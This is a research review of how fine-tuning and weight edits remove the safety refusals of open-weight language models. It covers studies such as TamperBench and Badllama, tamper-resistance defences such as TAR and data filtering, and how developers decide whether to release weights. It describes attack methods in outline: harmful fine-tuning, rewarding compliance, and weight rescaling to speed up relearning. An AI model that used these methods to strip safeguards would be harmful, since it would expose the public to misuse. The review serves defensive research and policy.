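Refusals that come from training are part of the weights, so an attacker can't just leave them out. But adversarial training protects these refusals only against changes to the input, because it holds the weights fixed while searching for the worst case. An attacker who holds the weights can change them, and the training objective doesn't penalise a model whose refusals disappear after a small change to its weights.

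Suppose a toy model refuses a request whenever its score, a + b + 3, is above zero, where a and b are two numbers that describe the request. Both start at 0, and an attacker may change each by up to 1. The lowest score the attacker can reach is 1, so the model always refuses. An attacker who can edit the model can change the 3 to −3, which makes the highest possible score −1, so the model never refuses. A real network has no single constant like this, but an attacker can find a suitable change to its weights by fine-tuning, with the same kind of gradient steps that trained it to refuse.

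The first clear evidence came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes over ten harmful examples largely undid its refusals and cost less than $0.20. The researchers did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without holding the weights, and as far as they could tell, the service's checks on training data did not flag the examples. They took the result as a sign that safety training had made only fairly superficial changes to the model.

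In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a private copy of an open-weight model on one graphics processor for less than $200. Its refusal rate fell to about 1% on two tests, and it kept its general abilities on two others.

### TamperBench

Those experiments each covered only a few models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, including one with circuit breakers and two with forms of adversarial training.

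The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on every model. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, in some cases translated or combined with jailbreak techniques. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, as an ordinary business might. One altered the model's internal representations as it ran, without changing the weights. For each pair of model and tampering method, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate.

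Tampering can also make a model less capable, and a model that complies with harmful requests but gives wrong answers is of little use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore considered only settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. Among these, they chose the setting with the highest harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are.

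Every model, including the five hardened ones, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Each of the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced an average score between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Altering internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, so changing the weights seems to give an attacker more power than white-box access alone. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals, so a company can damage a model's safeguards by accident.

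Adversarial training and circuit breakers barely changed how often Llama 3 models refused harmful requests after harmful tampering. The ordinary model still refused about 10% on average, and the versions with adversarial training or circuit breakers refused about 9% to 13%. Only TAR, a method designed specifically against tampering, did clearly better, with 38%. But TAR's highest harmfulness score was still 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model, and before any tampering it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model.

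Not all of the harmfulness behind the 0.74 figure comes from tampering, since Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. The scores also depend on the grader. Across the harmful attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 model averaged 0.85 with the main grader and 0.76 with another. A high score from either grader doesn't show that the model's instructions would work, since an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. The finding that tampering defeated refusals in every model is much more reliable than any particular score.

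Larger models don't seem easier to defend. In smaller trials with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and Llama 3 with 70 billion reached 0.93. Both scored higher than the 8-billion-weight models in their families under the same kind of attack, though the searches weren't identical.

### What removal costs

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model with 45 minutes of computing that cost less than $2.50. The model's performance on standard tests barely changed. Volkov estimates that the computing time for this kind of work fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

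By contrast, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they concern different models and Volkov's excludes the researcher's time and the training examples. But even if removing a leading model's safeguards cost $1 million, that would be less than a hundredth of the cost of building the model. The difference is so large because a model acquires most of its knowledge during its long initial training, which the attacker doesn't have to pay for.

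A defender can try to make safeguards slower to remove, but the delay may have to be very long to matter. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make the work too burdensome.

Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because others can then download the result. Volkov notes that a high-quality version of Llama 3 without refusals appeared online 20 days after the original's release. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

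### What still limits the attacker

The cost and skill required deter some people. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the ability or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. Very large models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) calls this size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because anyone with enough hardware could offer an altered copy as an online service.

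Defences against tampering can stop a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful examples, one carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. It helped much less on another model, and none of the defences in this test kept the score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack. An attacker with the weights has no obvious reason to accept such limits, so these defences mostly protect against accidents and careless attackers.

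Tampering also adds less risk when the original model already refuses poorly. In a pilot test, the counter-terrorism group Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return. Two models with their safeguards deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

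A second limit is that tampering can damage the model's abilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced the quality of answers by 10 to 30 percentage points. In TamperBench, the setting that made an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Both results suggest that careless tampering leaves the attacker with a less capable model. But even with Hossain and colleagues' 10% cap, which excluded such failures, every model still scored above 0.74. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* also found that the damage shrinks as models get larger.

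In the same work, larger models know more but also refuse more reliably, so the amount of dangerous help they give stays roughly constant with size. Once the safeguards are removed, larger models give more dangerous help than smaller ones, which a developer who tests only the intact model would miss.

An attacker who holds the weights also can't make a model do more than it is able to learn. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. That result was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it is only weak evidence about more capable open-weight models released since.

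The most promising defence is to keep dangerous subjects out of the training data. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* concludes that current safeguards suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place, which is why they are so easy to remove. If the model never learned a subject, the attacker has to train the model on it, which takes suitable material and perhaps some expertise. However, Casper and colleagues note that such a model can still answer questions about the subject from a document that the user supplies.

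It is also unclear how much slower the teaching would be. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, fine-tuned two versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on questions about hazardous biology. One had learned from unfiltered data and the other from data without such material. They then repeated the test on the filtered model after a cheap mathematical rewriting of its weights, which leaves its answers unchanged but alters how it responds to further training. Accuracy after the same amount of fine-tuning was:

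| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for this trick. Their first column supports that, but the second is less clear. The rewriting closed only about 60% of the gap on new questions, which better test whether the model has learned the subject. With three runs per model, the remaining 6 points could be a real benefit of filtering or chance.

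## Training safeguards to survive changes to the weights

Researchers have tried to prepare models for altered weights in much the same way that adversarial training prepares them for altered inputs, by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning before release. Other methods erase dangerous knowledge, keep it out of the training data or try to make it slow to learn. Most of these defences withstand brief attacks but fail when the attacker trains for longer or changes the attack slightly. Filtering the training data has worked best so far, though it is unclear how much of the model's resistance comes from the missing knowledge.

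### The objective

The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ · E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights an attacker gets by fine-tuning θ. L_safe is low if the safeguard still works with those weights, and E is the average over a range of simulated attackers. L_keep is low if the model behaves normally on harmless text before any attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

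TAR's objective uses an average where the min-max objective for images uses the worst case, so TAR doesn't specifically train against the most damaging attacker. The attacker's budget is also harder to set. For images it is a distance in brightness, but here it is an amount of training. Tamirisa and colleagues considered an attacker who can run roughly 500 training steps. They excluded anyone with a large share of the computation needed to train the model from scratch, since that attacker could build a model without safeguards. Many possible budgets fall between those two amounts.

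### How TAR simulates the attacker

For hazardous knowledge, training goes as follows:

1. Install an ordinary safeguard by training the model to turn its internal activations on hazardous text into random noise.
2. Copy the current weights and let a simulated attacker fine-tune the copy for 64 steps.
3. At several points along the attack, compute the gradient of L_safe on a separate batch of hazardous text.
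4. Compute the gradient of L_keep at the original weights. This loss combines ordinary next-token prediction on harmless text with a penalty for drifting from the activations the model had after step 1.
5. Discard the copy and use both gradients to update the original weights.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

In step 5, TAR computes the gradient of L_safe at the attacked weights but applies it to the original ones, as if the attack added the same change whatever the original weights were. This is an approximation, since the exact gradient would require backpropagating through all 64 attack steps. PGD training uses a similar approximation, with some support from Danskin's theorem. The theorem doesn't cover TAR, because the attacker and the defender optimise different losses.

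The choice of L_safe matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss jump for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, which kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

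### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and tested it on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about expert knowledge related to weapons. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Guessing scores 25%, and a successful defence keeps accuracy close to that:

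| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Next best method, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This is a large improvement, and it shows that training against 64-step attacks can give some protection against much longer ones. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the average over 26 attacks overstates the protection. TAR kept accuracy near chance against most attacks but did worse against some that trained only a small set of added weights and some that used unfamiliar learning rates.

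TAR's protection also depends on which attacks it simulates during training. An earlier version averaged 44.9% accuracy after the biology attacks, and one kind of two-stage attack raised its accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a short version of that attack to the training lowered the average to 35.2% and the accuracy after the two-stage attack to 29.7%. This helps developers who know which attack to expect, but it also suggests that TAR, like adversarial training for images, protects mainly against attacks that resemble those in its training.

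This training lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 points, from about 68% to between 55% and 61%. As with β in TRADES, the developer can adjust λ₁ to trade general accuracy for resistance to attack. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 lowered the biology model's score on general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%, and its score on hazardous questions after the attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%.

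TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Where the safeguard held, the attack usually ruined the model's general abilities too. The defender may welcome that, but an honest user whose fine-tuning data happens to contain some hazardous material could ruin their own copy. Fine-tuning on clearly unrelated material still worked. Training the biology-protected model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous-biology score by only 2 points.

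### Re-tests of TAR

The first version of the TAR paper reported resistance at 1,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues then found that this result depended on the order in which the attacker's data arrived. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a widely used software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had presented the data only in orders that TAR had already trained against. After they fixed the bug, the defence held consistently for 500 steps and unpredictably between 500 and 1,000. They also found hazardous text in their supposedly harmless dataset. This text had left the model open to certain prompts until they cleaned the data and retrained.

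Qi and colleagues also re-tested representation noising, described below. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original papers. None of these changes requires understanding how a defence works.

Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that simple methods without fine-tuning had success rates of 16% to 96% against TAR and another defence, SEAM, though TAR usually resisted them better than SEAM.

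One response is to simulate stronger attackers. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, resistance lasted longer as they lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) develops this idea in a method called PATCHER, and reports that its advantage over other defences persists as the real attack gets longer. However, a defence can weaken under longer attacks and still keep its advantage over the others.

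### Scrambling or erasing what the model knows

Fine-tuning works quickly partly because it can build on features the model already has. Representation noising tries to destroy the features that harmful answers depend on. In simplified form, its loss is:

L_align − β · L_harm + α · R

L_align rewards refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. L_harm is the model's loss on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. R measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random noise, so minimising it makes them more like noise. In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time after tampering with a model trained this way, slightly more often than against the Llama 3 model with ordinary refusal training. The comparison is rough because the model trained this way was an older Llama 2, but it shows no sign of strong protection.

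Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. Some methods raise the model's loss on text about the subject, and others redirect the activations that the text produces. Fine-tuning can restore much of the knowledge. RMU, a common method, cut the Llama 3 model's biology score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks raised it to 64.9% on average. In one attack on a model treated with LLMU, another method, the attacker's loss fell in under 20 steps to the level at which the knowledge returns.

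The usual explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI take this view in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, also found that unlearning can lower a model's current score without stopping it from learning. They started with a model that had never trained on a set of facts about 20 fictional authors. They applied four unlearning methods using some of the facts, then fine-tuned each resulting model on different facts about the same authors. The score for reproducing those facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO,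 another of the methods. Because the original model had never trained on the facts, fine-tuning was teaching them rather than recovering hidden knowledge.

### Making a subject hard to learn

Li and colleagues therefore try to block the learning itself. Many units in a language model have almost no slope when their input is strongly negative, so very little gradient passes through them. Their method, gradient sealing, uses this in three stages:

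1. Train a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject, and note which units' inputs rise the most.
2. Return to the original weights and train the model to make those inputs strongly negative on forbidden text.
3. During the same training, suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

The disposable copy is a fairly good guide to what a later attacker's training will change. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues ranked the units by how much they changed in the copy, and again by how much they changed when the model learned different facts about the same authors. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.617. But blocking all updates through the top 10% of units in each layer reduced learning by only 24%.

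The full method resisted later fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods across several families of models. But flat slopes also made several image defences look robust until Athalye and colleagues found ways around them, and an attacker who controls the weights can change the ones that make the slopes flat. Gradient sealing therefore needs testing by people who know how it works and are trying to undo it.

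### When the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and sorted them by aim. "Anchoring" defences, including TAR and representation noising, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let the model learn it, but are meant to make the same training wreck its general abilities. SEAM, for instance, trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for harmless ones. Fine-tuning that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at harmless ones.

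All fifteen defences are designed for a limited attacker, such as one who makes a small change to the weights or trains for a few steps. A real attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the finished model. To find out how much this matters, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences, not including TAR or representation noising, to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful answers for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates.

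In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022. After three epochs at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to Llama 3.1. Its six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

Zloczower and colleagues describe the defences as delaying the attack in most cases. Even this may overstate their effect, because in most runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model.

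One defence, VAA, did hold on the Zephyr model. It trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights, and it kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model scored only 42.5% on general ability before any attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. On another model, Qwen3, the attack raised harmfulness to 0.241 but cut general ability from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, so the attacker would have gained very little. Each combination had only one run, on one dataset, so the individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern.

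### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer can avoid having to erase knowledge from a model by never teaching it that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it labels hazardous. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.4% of the main training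 data.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. After 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, but it did not bring back the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

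Step counts from different papers are hard to compare, because a step can contain very different amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and running it longer would cost little more. They think the main obstacle for an attacker is finding good training material. WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to put together.

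Filtering training data alone doesn't stop a model from using hazardous documents in its prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who both supplied such documents and fine-tuned the model. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to tamper with, perhaps because writing an insult requires no specialised knowledge. Teaching the model false biology as a further defence brought no clear benefit and often raised its score on the hazardous questions.

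### Recovery time, and the same model in a different form

Rosati and colleagues asked whether missing information can guarantee that a model will be slow to learn. They define recovery time as the number of updates an attacker needs:

τ = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ c

Here θₜ denotes the weights after t updates, L is the loss on the attacker's data, and c is the loss at which the attack counts as successful. The recovery time τ depends on the attacker's optimiser and step size as well as on the model. Guaranteeing tamper resistance would require proving a lower bound on τ.

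A model with two weights, a and b, shows why missing information can't provide one. The model multiplies its input by a · b, and the attacker wants that product to be 1. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the task, whatever b is. With a squared-error loss, a learning rate of 0.01 and inputs of 1 or −1, one gradient step raises the product from 0 to 0.01 · b²:

| Value of b | Output at release | Product after one step |
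|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0.00016 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.64 |

All four models behave identically at release. Gradient descent makes no progress when b is 0, but gets most of the way in one step when b is 8. Anyone who holds the weights can turn the third model into the fourth by multiplying b by 8 and dividing a by 8, which leaves the product ab unchanged.

Large language models also contain pairs of weight matrices that they multiply together, so a similar rescaling works on them. It requires one pass over those weights and no training data. Rosati and colleagues applied it to the *Deep Ignorance* models, making a filtered one learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions:

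| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The slowed model had seen all the hazardous text, yet it took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model and did slightly worse on new questions. A slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, and a developer who tests only the released form of the weights may overestimate how long an attacker will need.

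The same applies to unlearning. Rosati and colleagues made a small language model unlearn two news topics and then fine-tuned it to classify them again. Recovery took 280 steps, or 25 after rescaling, though this was a single run.

Their stronger claim, that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is only an artefact of how the weights are written, goes beyond the evidence. They sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. By their own reasoning, the fair comparison is between the fastest form of each, and the unfiltered model might again have been faster. They also used the same learning rate for every version, although another of their experiments shows that changing the learning rate can have exactly the same effect as rescaling. They recorded accuracy only every 25 updates, so the original difference, between 125 and 150 updates, is a single measurement interval.

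The attacks also differed, since Rosati and colleagues trained on about 1,200 test-style questions and O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of scientific text. The new experiment therefore doesn't show what rescaling would do to the 10,000-step result. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. Their proof rules out a guarantee based on missing information alone. A guarantee would also have to limit how quickly the attacker's training can make progress, however the attacker chooses to write the weights.

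### Encrypting the weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI describe early proposals to encrypt a model's weights and manage the keys on the graphics processor, so that nobody can run or change the model without authorisation. Researchers have not yet demonstrated this on a model as large as the leading ones. The protection would also depend on the hardware, because the processor must decrypt the weights to use them. If one person extracted the decrypted weights, everyone else could copy them.

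A related proposal is to train the model so that selected abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer leaves out of the public release. Attackers can't decrypt a module they never received, but they could still try to teach the model the missing abilities. So far the method has worked only on small models.

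## Deciding whether to release the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out its filters and, as TamperBench showed, train away its refusals. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore can't count on either, and has to judge the model as it would be after a capable attacker has worked on it. In practice that means answering four questions:

1. How dangerous is the model once someone has removed its refusals and trained it to be as good as possible at harmful tasks?
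2. How much does that add to what people can already download?
3. If it adds too much, which kinds of access would still be useful to people while leaving the developer some control?
4. Will the answers still hold in a year, when nobody can take the weights back?

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently their models refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the version the developer releases. They tested gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025, on one set of long-answer questions about biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

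The tester has to decide how strong an attacker to imitate. Wallace and colleagues assumed one who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Most attackers have far less, but they can download a version of the model that a better-equipped team has altered.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

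Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors as well as specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

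| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | o3 without refusals, three open-weight models, human experts | o3 |
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly from no longer refusing | Little or none |
| Result against o3 | One point better on one of four in-house tests, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| Clearest weakness | Worse than experts at finding errors in protocols | Completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints |

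According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field, even after this training. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

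The second conclusion has weaker support than the first because it compares the unmodified gpt-oss with unmodified rivals. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open model in the biology tests, but nobody had fine-tuned the rivals. Wallace and colleagues expect that this exaggerated its lead. They may well be right, but an attacker choosing between models would want to know how each performs after fine-tuning, and the study didn't test the rivals that way.

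### What the test can miss

A worst-case test is itself an attack, so a reassuring result may only mean that the attack was too weak. Wallace and colleagues list several possible weaknesses in theirs. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, and they didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. That last omission may not matter much, because o4-mini, a closed model trained without the filtering, did about as well as gpt-oss on the biology tests. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss.

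The cybersecurity result seems the most likely to become outdated. Many of the model's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches. An attacker who keeps the weights can try again whenever someone writes better software for running agents. They can also make many attempts at the same task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching open-source code offline, but would be conspicuous against a live system.

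Developers who compare each release only with existing models can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose every new model scores 3 points above the best open model before it, which most developers would call a marginal difference. After ten releases, open models score 30 points higher, although no single decision looked risky. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

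Few developers have published a test of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found such a test only for gpt-oss, though they caution that other developers may have run tests without reporting them. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, without repeating the study. The company reasons in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* that the old result still applies because it added no biology or cybersecurity data.

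At least one other developer has since run a similar test. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning the company's Inkling models to comply with harmful requests. The altered models gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. This test appears to be milder than OpenAI's, because the post describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. The post also gives no scores.

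### Between full release and none

A developer who doesn't like the test results has other choices besides locking the model away:

| Option | What users get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from the developer's copy | Filter, log, close accounts, replace the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version on the developer's computers | All of the above, and inspect the training data |
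| Controlled download | A copy, after vetting | Choose who receives it, until someone leaks it |
| Staged release | Hosted access first, the weights later | Everything before the weights go out, almost nothing afterwards |
| Withheld capabilities | A download without certain knowledge or components | Keep back the missing part, but not stop others from trying to replace it |
| Full release | A copy for anyone | Publish filters, warnings and newer versions, which users may ignore |

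Hosted fine-tuning gives users many of the benefits of open weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that it is less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor customers and revoke access. It is still riskier than ordinary hosted access, since the experiment that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals used this kind of service.

The best-known staged release of 2026 was Z.AI's GLM-5.3. On 14 August the Chinese company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

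A head start like this helps with flaws that defenders can find, fix and get users to patch in time, and two weeks is not long for that. Once the weights were released, the restrictions on who could use the model's hacking skills no longer applied to anyone with a copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for that requirement.

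Developers usually withhold a capability by filtering the training data, which is the most durable safeguard so far. They could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on their own server, so that every request still passes through the server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and nobody knows how hard that would be for a large model. Constantly sending data between the two parts also slows the model.

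Licence terms offer much less protection than any of these. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

### Where to draw the line

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote, sorts models into three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even if people modify it. A yellow model should be offered only through staged, gated or hosted access. A red model should not be released until the developer has reassessed it. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

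To place a model, the developer considers what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, who might do so, where people will run it, and how well society could cope. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted service may therefore be unacceptable in a downloadable model. This is sensible, but the framework has no formula for combining the four considerations, so two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and disagree.

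Restraint by one developer also achieves little if another publishes something similar. Özcan and colleagues propose widening access only as a developer demonstrates safety, but they found no commonly adopted standard for demonstrating it. One company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

### The public debate of 2026

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Bordoloi's *The Weight of the World* reports that twenty-five companies had signed it and that the number doubled within hours. Anthropic was the most prominent sceptic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that capable open models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had never sought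 a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", as quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The worry that a release can't be undone is well founded. When outside testers found that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the model encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

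But the benefits of open weights are just as concrete. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive records can run a model without sending data to anyone, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one themselves. Mozilla's chief technology officer says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open models can cost up to 50 times less than the leading closed ones for routine work. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that open weights help activists living under authoritarian governments. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute, considers preventing an extreme concentration of power the clearest reason for openness. Safety research also benefits, because most of the experiments on tampering needed weights that the researchers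 could change.

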